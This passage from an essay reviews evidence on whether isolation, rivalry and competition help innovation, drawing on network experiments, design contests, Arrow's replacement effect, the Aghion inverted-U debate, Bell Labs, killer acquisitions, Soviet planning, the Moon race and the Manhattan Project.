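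Derex and Boyd also made knowledge unusually easy to keep by having the computer record each player's new ingredients and how to make them. Real communities forget things, especially small and isolated ones, so Derex and Boyd expect the best amount of contact to lie between complete isolation and complete openness. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) later found such a middle point using a model that varied how fragmented populations were.

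The best number of links between people depends on the aim. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* reports a model in which adding links always raised the highest level of development the group reached. But the average payoff was greatest with a moderate number of links, and the number of different traits people invented fell steadily as links increased. A fully connected society might therefore develop a few technologies further than a divided one but invent fewer kinds of thing.

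### Why the results conflict

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. As Derex and Boyd point out, players in Mason and Watts's game could move between any two spots on the map. A group gathered around a poor spot could escape as soon as one member made a lucky guess. Quick sharing did little lasting harm there, and it let everyone benefit from the guess. In the remedy game, a player could not jump to B3 without first developing B1 and B2.

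*Impact of network structure on collective learning* supports this explanation. It describes 16 data-science competitions in which participants tried to improve statistical models. Participants could change their own models only in small steps, so the only way to make a large change was to copy a model someone else had already built. Groups whose networks spread information more slowly found better solutions in every trial.

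The best network also depends on how hard the best solutions are to find. In the experiments and simulations in *Learning along with others* (2013), more local networks did better on harder problems. If a problem has one good solution and every improvement leads towards it, keeping people apart has no benefit.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation, which is that people can collaborate with colleagues as well as copy them. In their simulation, 16 agents search for the highest peak in a landscape with many lower ones. Each agent can see the points next to it and some more distant points that match its skill. An agent that *copies* moves to the position of its most successful contact if that is better than anything it can see. An agent that *collaborates* stays where it is and asks what its contacts, with their different skills, would notice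 from there, as a cardiologist might consult a neurologist about a patient.

Agents that only copied did better when they were linked in a line, each to its immediate neighbours, than when they were all linked to one another. Agents that only collaborated did better when fully connected. On difficult landscapes, the best solution found by a fully connected group of copiers was worse than the best found by the same number of agents that did not communicate.

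Copying did raise the average quality of solutions, because agents with worse solutions could switch to better ones. When agents only collaborated, some found excellent solutions and the rest never caught up. Akçakır and colleagues found that a highly connected group got both benefits when its agents collaborated first and copied later. For open-ended innovation, the best solution probably matters more than the average, because one group's discovery can spread afterwards.

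Akçakır and colleagues suggest that this distinction reconciles Lazer and Friedman's findings with Mason and Watts's. It may not explain the difference between the two studies, because Mason and Watts's players learned where their contacts had searched and what they had earned there, which is closer to copying. The freedom to jump anywhere on the map seems a more likely explanation.

Whether slow or fast networks do better also depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that slow networks do better when people copy whoever has the highest score, while fast networks do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts. In the second case, several people must adopt a new solution before it spreads, so a single early success is less likely to take over the whole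 group.

It may also be possible to share data while keeping interpretations separate. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem and varied who could communicate with whom. In tightly clustered networks, where most of a person's contacts were also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but produced less varied theories about it. This suggests that a research system should spread data widely and let people interpret it separately for a while. Neither a central authority nor a set of rival powers would do this automatically, because an authority could easily circulate its own interpretation along with the data, and rivals have a reason to keep the data secret.

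### Rivalry between creators

In all these network experiments, the researchers varied who could learn from whom. Testing the effect of rivalry requires varying how much people lose when somebody else does well.

The economist Daniel Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 online logo design contests. In each contest, a business offered a prize, on average about $250, and freelance designers could enter as many logos as they liked. The business rated entries from one to five stars during the contest and gave the whole prize to one designer at the end. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new logo resembled the designer's earlier ones.

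Designers who had a top rating and no serious rival mostly made small changes to the logo that had earned it. They were more likely to try something original when another designer also had a top rating. With many highly rated rivals, designers tended to stop entering new work.

This pattern makes sense if originality is a gamble. A designer who is clearly ahead doesn't need to take the risk. One with a single strong rival has perhaps an even chance of winning, and a fresh idea might be enough to win. With ten strong rivals, even an excellent logo will probably lose, so it isn't worth the effort. Gross did not assign rivals to designers at random, so the cause is somewhat uncertain, but the contests involved real professionals and real clients.

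Independence alone might not have been enough here, because a dozen designers with guaranteed incomes could each have kept polishing a first idea. Rivalry pushed them further, but a moderate amount was enough, and the client, a single decision-maker, supplied it by offering a prize.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, controlled the amount of rivalry directly. Their 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, reviewers drawn from the other participants each scored three pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them, and pictures with high scores went on display. In one version, each displayed picture earned a fixed reward. In the competitive version, the successful artists shared the reward, so each additional success reduced what the others earned.

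Competition made the pictures more diverse and more innovative over time. It also made the reviewers less fair and less likely to agree with one another. Balietti wrote in The Conversation that a consistent number of reviewers deliberately gave low scores to people who had submitted to the same exhibition.

Balietti and colleagues asked 620 outsiders, who had nothing to gain, to rate the pictures. By their ratings, competition did not raise average creativity. Balietti told Times Higher Education that "more diverse does not mean better". Competition caused participants to reject many more good pictures, but without it they accepted more poor ones. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, competition made the screening stricter, partly for dishonest reasons.

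Sharing a prize led the two teams to choose the same approach, but it led the artists to make different kinds of pictures. Both teams knew that approach A was clearly more promising, whereas no kind of picture has such an advantage over all the others, and an artist can attract attention by being different. Rivals seem likely to spread out when many options are similarly promising, and to crowd together when one is far ahead. A young field with dozens of plausible ideas may therefore gain more variety from rivalry than an established field with one dominant method.

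The unfair reviews came from having rivals judge one another, which a contest doesn't require. Gross's designers competed at least as hard, but the client judged their work. Scientists usually can't find outside judges as easily, because the only people able to judge a specialised paper are often working on the same questions. Balietti suggests long-term funding, which would leave scientists with less to gain from holding a competitor back.

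Contests also affect who keeps searching. In a follow-up, *Stratified Reward Structures and Competition in Markets for Creative Production*, the rewards came in tiers. The top tier attracted many submissions, and filtering kept its standards high. But inequality among the producers increased, and those who fell behind were more likely to leave the market, which reduces the number of independent searchers. If each searcher has a 20% chance of success, going from five searchers to three lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 67% to 49%.

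## Do firms innovate more under competition?

Competition can drive innovative firms out of a market and leave the rest with too little money for research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter raised this worry in 1943. A firm pays for research before it knows whether the research will succeed, and recovers the money only if it can charge more than its production costs for a while. If rivals copy the invention at once, the price falls to the cost of production and the inventor makes a loss. According to a review by Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Schumpeter also thought competing firms would have less money to spend on research. This shortage matters less if a firm with a good idea can borrow or find investors.

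Schumpeter concluded that large firms with market power, meaning the ability to keep prices above cost, were better placed to innovate than the small competing firms of economics textbooks. Large firms do seem to innovate more. *Firm Size and Innovative Performance* (Bachmann and Kataishi, 2025) combined 655 estimates from 95 studies and found that size had a positive effect on innovation on average, though the effect varied with how the studies measured size and innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, treats this as support for Schumpeter in *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025).

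But evidence about firm size is not evidence about market power, since a huge firm may face several huge rivals and a small shop may be the only one in town. *Innovative performance and firm size*, an earlier analysis of the same period's literature, also found signs of publication bias. According to *Innovation, Firm Size and Market Structure*, an older OECD survey, research spending rises roughly in proportion to firm size above a certain threshold. In that case, one firm with 100,000 employees would spend about as much on research as ten firms with 10,000 each.

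### What an invention is worth

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow replied to Schumpeter by showing that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

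Suppose customers buy $100-p$ units of a product at price $p$, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 60 to 40. The value of the invention depends on who owns it:

- **A monopolist** with unit cost $c$ makes the most profit by charging $(100+c)/2$. Before the invention it charges 80, sells 20 units and makes 400. Afterwards it charges 70, sells 30 and makes 900. It gains 500.
- **An inventor selling to a competitive industry** finds firms selling 40 units at a price of 60, which just covers their costs. They will pay a royalty of up to 20 per unit, since they can always go back to the old method. The price stays at 60 and the inventor collects 800.
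- **A planner who counts all benefits** sells the product at cost, so the price falls from 60 to 40. The 40 units people already bought each cost 20 less, which is worth 800. People also buy 20 more units, which are worth 10 more than they cost on average, adding 200. The total is 1,000.

If the research costs 600, the inventor will do it and the monopolist won't. If it costs 900, only the planner will.

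A more radical invention changes the comparison:

| Unit cost after the invention | Gain to the monopolist | Gain to the inventor | Gain to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 3,250 |

The monopolist now gets 80% of what the inventor gets, up from 63%. But the inventor gets only 62% of what the planner gets, down from 80%. The cost is now so low that the inventor earns the most by letting the price fall to 55, so customers keep some of the benefit. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

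Arrow's monopolist faces no threat of replacement, because nobody else can invent or enter the market. If an outsider could get the invention instead, it could charge just under 60, take all the customers and make almost 800, leaving the monopolist with nothing. The invention would then be worth 900 to the monopolist, the full profit it would make with it. The threat of replacement nearly doubles what the monopolist would pay, even if no replacement happens. Griffith and Van Reenen credit Gilbert and Newbery (1982) with the general point that a monopolist may outbid a newcomer for an invention.

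Arrow's ranking also applies to cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than a firm facing competition to introduce a new product, if the new product is better than the old one. This exception is a problem for arguments that apply Arrow's ranking to open-ended innovation, which depends a good deal on new products.

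### Monopolists and planners

In the first example, the planner values the invention twice as highly as the safe monopolist does, and more highly than the competitive inventor does. Arrow's result is therefore not an argument against a unified world, even though a monopolist and a planner are both single decision-makers. Arrow thought that governments or other funders not seeking a profit would have to pay for much research. He expected private firms to neglect basic research most, because its main users are other researchers, who are hard to charge.

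The planner has this advantage only if it wants the benefits that Arrow's calculation includes. A world authority that cared only about its income from the product would gain 500, like the monopolist. A ruler who expected an invention to weaken the regime might pay to prevent it.

Even a public body may consider only some of the benefits of competition. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study by Bhattacharya (2021) of US Navy research contests, in which several firms develop prototypes and at most one wins the production contract. Bhattacharya estimated that letting more firms build prototypes would produce better inventions and benefit society. The Navy lets in fewer, apparently because it cares more about its own costs.

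The planner in the example, like Hopenhayn and Squintani's, also knows beforehand what the invention will be worth. Arrow mentions his colleague Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky inventions and centralise research too much, although better policies could reduce the centralisation.

### Creative destruction

Schumpeter expected powerful firms to lose their position eventually, and he described capitalism as a process of *creative destruction*, in which new products and methods displace old ones. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical theory of growth on this idea, and in 2025 they shared half of the Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). The historian Joel Mokyr won the other half for work on what sustained growth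 requires.

In Aghion and Howitt's theory, each innovator earns profits until a later one takes over. This replacement drives growth, but it also makes each invention less rewarding. Ignoring interest, an invention that earns $10 million a year is worth $200 million if it lasts 20 years and $50 million if it lasts five. In their 1992 model, tougher competition also discourages innovation by reducing the innovator's profits, as Schumpeter had argued. The theory assumes that there is always another improvement to find, so it is not evidence that innovation will go on forever.

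Data from British firms seemed to contradict the 1992 model. In the 1990s, Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found more innovation in industries that faced more imports or were less concentrated. Within an industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more. These findings are compatible, since a leading firm may have the most to gain from innovating while rivals still make it try harder.

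*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tries to reconcile theory and data by proposing that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, in an upside-down U. To see why, suppose two firms with equally good technology each make a profit of 20. If one gets a step ahead, it makes 50 and the other makes nothing. Getting ahead is therefore worth 30 to a firm that is level with its rival, and catching up is worth 20 to a firm that is behind.

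Now suppose customers become quicker to switch to a cheaper seller. Equal firms make only 5 each, while a leader still makes 50. Getting ahead is now worth 45 to an equal firm, but catching up is worth only 5 to a laggard. Stronger competition has therefore given equal firms more reason to innovate and laggards less.

The overall effect depends on how many industries have equal firms, which also depends on competition. When competition is weak, laggards soon catch up and equals have little reason to innovate, so most industries have equal firms and more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, one of the equals soon pulls ahead and the laggard gives up, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. Leaders in this model don't innovate, because followers automatically learn the leader's previous technique and nobody can get more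 than one step ahead, so innovation in an industry stalls when the laggard gives up.

### Does the curve hold up?

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how low profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to the median. Because successful inventions can themselves reduce competition, they also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation and the European single market, and found a curve of much the same shape.

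The statistician Andrew Gelman was suspicious of the original analysis because it fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere if it rises and then flattens. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), he fitted a curve that could rise, fall or level off, and found a probability of over 99% that the slope was first positive and then negative. But this result depended on the assumption that every industry's curve had the same shape. He also doubted that patents and profit margins were good measures of innovation and competition. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, he was baffled by some of the data, including the large number of patents in the furniture industry.

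The result may also depend on the period. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, used the same data but allowed the relationship to change in the early 1980s. The paper found that more competition was associated with more innovation until 1982, but found no relationship after that.

Studies of American manufacturing have also produced conflicting results. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found slightly less innovation where competition was stronger, while *Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) found faster technological progress in more competitive industries. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the relationship is positive more often than negative. The rising part of the curve seems better supported than the falling part.

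Some direct evidence supports Schumpeter's view that competition reduces the reward for inventing. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) compares patents granted to firms shortly before and after two of their rivals announced a merger. The patents granted afterwards were worth 2.8% more on average. This doesn't show that the firms would invent more, because their incentive also depends on how much they would earn without the invention.

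Studies of single industries come closer to showing how many rivals are enough. Griffith and Van Reenen describe work by Igami and Uetake (2020) on hard-disk makers, which merged until only three were left worldwide. Igami and Uetake's model implies that innovation rises as the number of firms grows from one to three, with no clear gain after that. For computer processors, by contrast, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its rival AMD, because processors last for years and Intel had to keep improving them to persuade owners to buy again. Customers would still have been worse off without AMD because prices would have been higher.

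A monopolist that makes durable products has to compete with the ones it has already sold. This could keep it innovating without rivals, but only while it needs customers to keep buying.

### Competition from China

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports to richer countries grew enormously. Chinese policy caused much of the increase, so economists have used the growth to study what happens when firms elsewhere suddenly face more competition.

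Griffith and Van Reenen summarise two prominent studies with opposite results. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that firms in 12 European countries cut jobs when they were more exposed to Chinese imports, but produced more patents and adopted more information technology. Job losses were much larger in low-tech firms, so employment also shifted towards more innovative ones. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that Chinese imports reduced patenting by American firms. The two studies used different methods, but applying the American study's method to the European data still gave a positive effect.

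Researchers on both sides have suggested that the inverted U could explain the different results. European markets were less competitive to begin with, so imports might have moved Europe up the rising side of the curve and the United States down the falling side. This is plausible, but the inverted U allows for either result, so it is easy to fit to both afterwards.

*Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* uses product descriptions to identify American firms that competed directly with a newly arrived Chinese firm, and finds that they innovated more than less affected firms. It also reproduces the negative result for whole industries, so an industry average may hide a positive response from the firms under the most pressure.

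Other countries also show a split between stronger and weaker firms. VoxEU's *Proximity to the frontier, markups, and the response of innovation* reports that Chinese competition reduced innovation overall in Chile, but that leaders and laggards differed much as Aghion and colleagues would expect. Georgia Tech's *Export Competition Increases Innovation — But Remains Understudied* (2025) reports that Chinese competition in export markets increased innovation overall in South Korea. Only the most productive firms innovated more, while weaker ones were more likely to close. A few years of patent data would capture the extra innovation but not what the closed firms might have tried later.

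### The Bell System

For much of the twentieth century, the Bell System ran most of the American telephone network as a protected monopoly. Researchers at its laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Claude Shannon, who also worked there, published the mathematical theory of information in 1948. Bell could afford research that might not pay off for decades because its customers couldn't switch to another telephone company. Arrow recognised that a large company with many small projects has a similar advantage, because it can insure itself against the failure of any one of them.

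Bell is strong evidence that an organisation can invent important things without close rivals. It is weaker evidence that monopoly helped, because nobody knows what other laboratories would have done with the same money. Bell also operated in a competitive economy, with universities and other firms to learn from.

In 1956, Bell settled a government lawsuit over its monopoly by agreeing to let anyone use its existing patents without paying royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 version of the paper put the overall increase at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

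The difference probably arose because Bell still ran the telephone network and made its own equipment. A small company could use a Bell patent to make a better hearing aid and sell it to anyone, but a company with a better telephone exchange had almost no customers except Bell.

The order created many new independent innovators without breaking up Bell or taking away its laboratories. A world authority could do something similar by publishing everything its own laboratories found. The telecommunications result suggests that publishing would achieve less in fields where the authority was also the only customer.

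### Buying rivals to stop their projects

A dominant firm can also buy a promising rival and end its research. Suppose that in Arrow's example, a start-up owns the unfinished invention and needs another 600 to complete it. It expects to earn 800 by undercutting the monopolist, for a net gain of 200. The monopolist would lose its profit of 400, so it buys the project for 300. Finishing the invention would cost the monopolist 600 and bring in only 500 more, so it stops the work. The start-up's owners and the monopolist are each 100 better off, but customers keep paying 80 instead of 60.

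*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines whether drug companies buy other firms to stop them from developing competing drugs. Buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one they already sold, especially if they faced little competition or the patent on their existing drug had many years left. The paper conservatively estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions it studied were "killer acquisitions". These were especially common just below the deal size that triggers antitrust review, which suggests that some buyers were trying to avoid review.

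Most drug acquisitions were not of this kind, and a ban on buying start-ups could do harm. Griffith and Van Reenen note that venture capitalists now often plan to sell a start-up to a large technology company instead of building it into a rival. In the example, the start-up's owners get 300 by selling and 200 by competing, so the prospect of a sale gives people more reason to start such projects, even though the buyer then abandons them.

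## How inventive were planned economies and state projects?

A drug company that buys a rival's project to shut it down is protecting the value of something it already owns. Oskar Lange, who wanted a planning board to set prices according to stock levels, thought socialist factories would have no such motive to hold inventions back. *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* (Schroeder, 1989) reports that Soviet officials also expected a central plan to avoid duplicate research, remove barriers to sharing information and put resources behind the most advanced technology.

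Output per worker in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe together fell from about 56% of the level in the main Western economies in 1960 to about half in 1987. Yet according to Schroeder, the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its income on research than other countries at a similar level of development.

### Inside a Soviet factory

Soviet planners told each factory what to make and arranged its materials and customers. A factory that lost money for years could count on the banks to pay its bills. Berliner (1992), in *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy*, writes that virtually no Soviet factory had ever closed. An engineer with a better product could not start a rival factory, and a Soviet patent certificate brought only one fairly small payment.

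New Soviet technology came mainly from research institutes under the industrial ministries. A ministry typically chose a factory to make a product only after an institute had finished designing it, so the designers had little contact with the people who would make or use it. Joseph Berliner, the leading Western authority on Soviet managers, thought this separation was the main organisational cause of slow innovation, according to Cocks (1978). Projects typically took more than twice as long as in the West, and many products were obsolete by the time they appeared.

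Berliner's *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976) examines prices, decision rules, incentives and organisation from the factory's side, and finds obstacles to innovation in all four. For example, the State Bank had to check that displaced workers had other jobs before it lent money for automation. Michael Kaser's review of the book suggests that Berliner may have read every word published in Moscow on the subject in the decade after 1965.

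Incentives were probably the worst obstacle. Managers depended heavily on bonuses for meeting output targets. The blog post *Invention Is Not The Same As Innovation* (2013) reports Berliner's estimate that the director of a coal mine could earn a bonus of up to 150% of base salary for beating the mine's target by 5%. Missing the target even slightly was very expensive for a manager.

Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 30 roubles for every month in which the factory meets its target. Installing a new machine would stop the production line for three months, costing the manager 90 roubles. After that, the factory would exceed its target and the manager would get an extra 5 roubles a month, so it would take 18 months to make up the loss. But planners who saw the higher output would raise the target, which economists call the *ratchet*. If they did so after nine months, the manager would have made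 back only 45 of the 90 roubles.

Schroeder reports that managers did make improvements of their own, but usually to cope with shortages, and only if they could hide the improvements from the authorities. In the example, a bonus of 50 roubles would have changed the manager's mind, but the special bonuses the government offered for innovation generally didn't make up for the risk. Managers also learned to make a small change to an old product, call it new and charge more for it. Customers bought it because they had little choice.

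Berliner thought that rewards could not replace competition, which he called an "invisible foot" because it kicks comfortable firms into trying something new. *Adam Smith's Invisible Foot* quotes his prediction that monopolies, whether socialist or capitalist, would produce "a world with very little technological change".

The Soviet record is weaker evidence that innovation needs competition than it looks. Soviet managers had no fear of rivals, but they also had bonuses that punished innovation and prices that made it hard to tell whether a new machine was worth having. A monopoly with better incentives might have done better, as the Bell System did. But the Soviet government tried to fix the problem with major reforms in 1965, 1968, 1973 and 1979, and Schroeder finds that they made no significant difference. This suggests that better incentives are hard to design within a central plan.

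### How far behind?

Berliner himself warned against exaggerating the failure. He cites an estimate by Abram Bergson that in 1975 Soviet workers produced 58% as much as American ones, while British workers produced 75% and Japanese workers 64%. Soviet workers had less equipment, and they produced about 73% of what Bergson would have expected from workers in a capitalist country with the same equipment per worker.

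Researchers at the University of Birmingham compared Soviet and Western technology in industries ranging from steelmaking to computers. Berliner reports that the Soviet Union was behind in most of them, but that there was no evidence that the gap widened between 1956 and 1976. Western technology was advancing quickly in those years, so Soviet technology must have been too. Schroeder, describing the same research, says the gap had clearly widened in computers, electronics and advanced chemicals, the fields that were changing fastest.

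Even a constant gap would not show that the Soviet Union could innovate on its own, because imitating takes less effort than inventing. Schroeder says that Soviet innovations tended to imitate foreign ones. If so, much of the Soviet Union's progress depended on competition in other countries. A planned economy that covered the whole world would have no foreign innovations to imitate.

### Kornai's list

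The Hungarian economist János Kornai compared capitalism and socialism by listing revolutionary new products and where they came from. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), he concludes that capitalism produced every such product for civilian use, including the computer and the mobile phone, and that the socialist system could at most develop new military products.

Luck can't easily explain such a one-sided result. Suppose that, given their population and wealth, we would expect socialist countries to introduce one in ten of these products. If a list had 50 independent products, the chance of finding no socialist ones would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The actual chance is higher because the products aren't independent. A country that leads in microprocessors, for example, has a head start in personal computers. The list is still strong evidence that socialist countries rarely introduced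 important consumer products.

However, Kornai chose the products himself and credited each one to the company that brought it to market. This makes sense if the question is who innovates, since an invention that stays in a laboratory hasn't become useful to anyone. But the list leaves out science, where the Soviet Union did much better. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov, shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with the American Charles Townes for work that led to the laser. The list also omits better ways of making old products, as well as weapons, the field in which the Soviet Union tried hardest.

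The list leaves out Soviet synthetic rubber, a civilian product. In 1926 the government announced a contest for a way to make it, and at the very end of 1927 Sergei Lebedev's group delivered a two-kilogram sample. According to *Innovation in the USSR*, a new factory was producing the material in 500-kilogram batches just over four and a half years later. This was fast, but the government knew exactly what it wanted because natural rubber already existed.

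Central control could also establish a new method quickly and then make it hard to abandon. Schlett (2015) describes how political determination brought industrial-style farming to Hungary under central planning. When economic conditions changed in the 1970s, socialist governments could not revise their policies, while capitalist economies adapted more flexibly.

### Rival designers under one plan

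Competition was common in the development of Soviet aircraft and missiles, as the historian David Holloway noted in 1984 (quoted in Siddiqi, 2014, *Fighting Each Other*). The Ministry of Defence could give the same requirements to two or more design bureaus, such as MiG, Sukhoi and Tupolev, and choose the better design. The ministry and the bureaus all belonged to the state, but a bureau's survival often depended on winning large contracts.

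The weapons industry therefore had independent search and rivalry inside a planned economy. Its customer, the ministry, could also refuse a bad product, which few Soviet shoppers could do. The ministry had good reason to be demanding, since an inferior fighter might face American ones.

The same methods went badly wrong in the race to the Moon. The United States ran its programme through a single agency, NASA. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* likens the Soviet programme to a "socialist version of a competitive market". Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched Sputnik, was developing a giant rocket called the N-1 and wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which could lift more. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, wanted propellants that didn't need to be kept extremely cold. These were highly toxic but suited military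 missiles, which had to be ready to launch at any moment.

In July 1962 a commission spent two weeks on the N-1's design and voted unanimously for Korolev's choice. Korolev and Glushko had both supported their arguments by describing what the Americans were doing, but their accounts were nearly opposite. Glushko then refused to build the engines. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, invited the two men and their wives to his country house and tried to reconcile them, but failed. The work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

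After losing, Glushko joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, and in 1967 they got approval for their own Moon rocket, though the government soon cancelled it. Smithsonian magazine compares them to a NASA contractor that loses a contract and carries on regardless. Chelomei and Korolev had also been working on separate ways to send cosmonauts round the Moon. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* describes an order for the two to look into combining the vehicle for flying round the Moon with the one for landing on it.

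The officials in charge were poorly placed to stop the duplication. Siddiqi writes that they knew too little about spacecraft to judge the proposals, and often approved several for the same job for fear of offending a designer's powerful friends. According to Lindroos, rival bureaus would build hardware before the leadership decided which craft would fly. Johnson (1995), in *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*, thinks that duplication and competition for resources probably led to the end of both the landing programme and the flight round the Moon.

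The Soviet Moon program failed for other reasons too. The government didn't commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy did. The armed forces controlled much of the money and thought the project was a waste. To save time and money, the engineers never tested the N-1 rocket's first stage, with its 30 engines, on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

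I would not blame rivalry alone even for the duplication.

The bureaus were rivals with independent ideas, but losing a decision did not reliably end a project. Designers kept going as long as they had friends in the Party. With better judges and firmer cancellations, the same rivalry might have cost much less.

The rivalry helped the Soviets lose the race, but it also sustained two lines of engine design. Kuznetsov used an efficient type of engine that American engineers had avoided because they thought it was beyond current technology. His engines eventually flew in 2013, on an American rocket. Glushko's engines went into Chelomei's Proton rocket, which launched satellites and space stations for decades.

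NASA's programme was more centralised, but private firms competed for the contracts to build its spacecraft and rockets. The agency also nearly missed an important idea. Its planners at first favoured landing one large ship on the Moon, either launched whole or assembled in orbit round the Earth. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, argued for leaving the main ship in orbit round the Moon and landing in a small one. When he couldn't persuade his colleagues, he wrote directly to a top NASA manager, and the agency adopted the plan in 1962. A single agency can use a dissenter's idea, but in this case that depended on one engineer's willingness to bypass the usual channels.

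### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of parallel research under one authority. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is hard to separate because it is chemically almost identical to the rest. Plutonium had to be made in a reactor. In 1942 the project's leaders were considering three ways to separate the uranium and two kinds of reactor. Nobody knew which would work in time, so they decided to pursue all five.

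The Manhattan Project's leaders dropped one method of separating uranium, the centrifuge, later that year and built enormous plants for the other two. One pushed uranium gas through very fine barriers, and the other used magnets. Both ran into trouble. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing another method for the Navy, which used differences in temperature. The project's leaders had looked at it and set it aside, but in 1944 they changed their minds and built a plant for it in a few months. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb went through all three plants, each enriching it further.

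This episode supports both sides of the argument. One authority paid for several approaches at once and combined them, which rival firms might have found difficult. But it had also rejected an approach that turned out to be useful, and that approach was available only because the Navy had its own budget and kept working on it.

Fear of a German bomb made the Americans willing to spend about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, although Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. An imagined rival was enough to create urgency for at least a few years. A world authority might therefore be able to create some urgency without a real opponent, though it would be harder to keep people convinced for a century.

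### Wartime research and what followed

The bomb project began as one of dozens of programmes under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the American government set up in 1941. The office contracted out most of its research to universities and companies, which developed radar, the mass production of penicillin and much else.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions that the office funded to trace the long-term effects of its spending. They found that the spending started clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with more new companies and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventive places attract more inventors and companies, which make them more inventive still.

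These clusters continued after the government closed the office at the war's end, so a planner can evidently start innovation that it no longer directs. But Gross and Sampat also found that the wartime spending permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies the office had funded. If a world authority had the same influence everywhere, the technologies it neglected might have no other country in which to develop.

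Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* argues that several of the office's methods are still useful, especially in a crisis, but warns against generalising too much from the war. The armed forces could say what they needed and would use it at once, whereas most new ideas in peacetime have no such customer.

### China's mixture

China today combines central direction with a great deal of rivalry. The central government names the industries it wants to develop, and provinces and cities support their own companies in those industries. Local officials have reason to compete because strong economic results can help their careers, though scholars disagree about how much those results matter compared with political connections.

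China's central government subsidised electric car buyers for more than a decade, until the end of 2022, but it did not pick one company to make the cars. Dozens of private and state-owned firms entered the market. When the carmaker Nio was running out of money in 2020, the city of Hefei led a 7 billion yuan rescue. A single national ministry might have let Nio fail, or might never have allowed so many carmakers to start.

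The same arrangement can keep weak firms going, because a city that has invested in a carmaker doesn't want it to close. It can also lead provinces to invest in the same industries. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop artificial intelligence, computing power and electric vehicles. The provinces had acted much like the two teams that both chose approach A, except that the central government had told them which industries it preferred.

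China shows that a strong central authority can permit fierce rivalry among firms and local governments. But Chinese firms also compete abroad, and the government is determined not to depend on foreign technology, so China's example doesn't show that a unified world could do without outside rivals.

### Goals, enemies and independent teams

The successful projects had a good deal in common:

| Case | Was the goal clear beforehand? | Outside pressure | Who did the work |
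|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet synthetic rubber | Yes | Dependence on imports | Entrants in a contest, then state factories |
| Soviet combat aircraft | Mostly | Western air forces | Rival state bureaus |
| Soviet Moon landing | Yes, but late | The United States | Rival state bureaus |
| American Moon landing | Yes | The Soviet Union | Private contractors under NASA |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Germany | Universities and companies under the army |
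| Other American wartime research | Mostly | Germany and Japan | Universities and companies |
| Chinese electric cars | Partly | Foreign carmakers | Private and state-owned firms |

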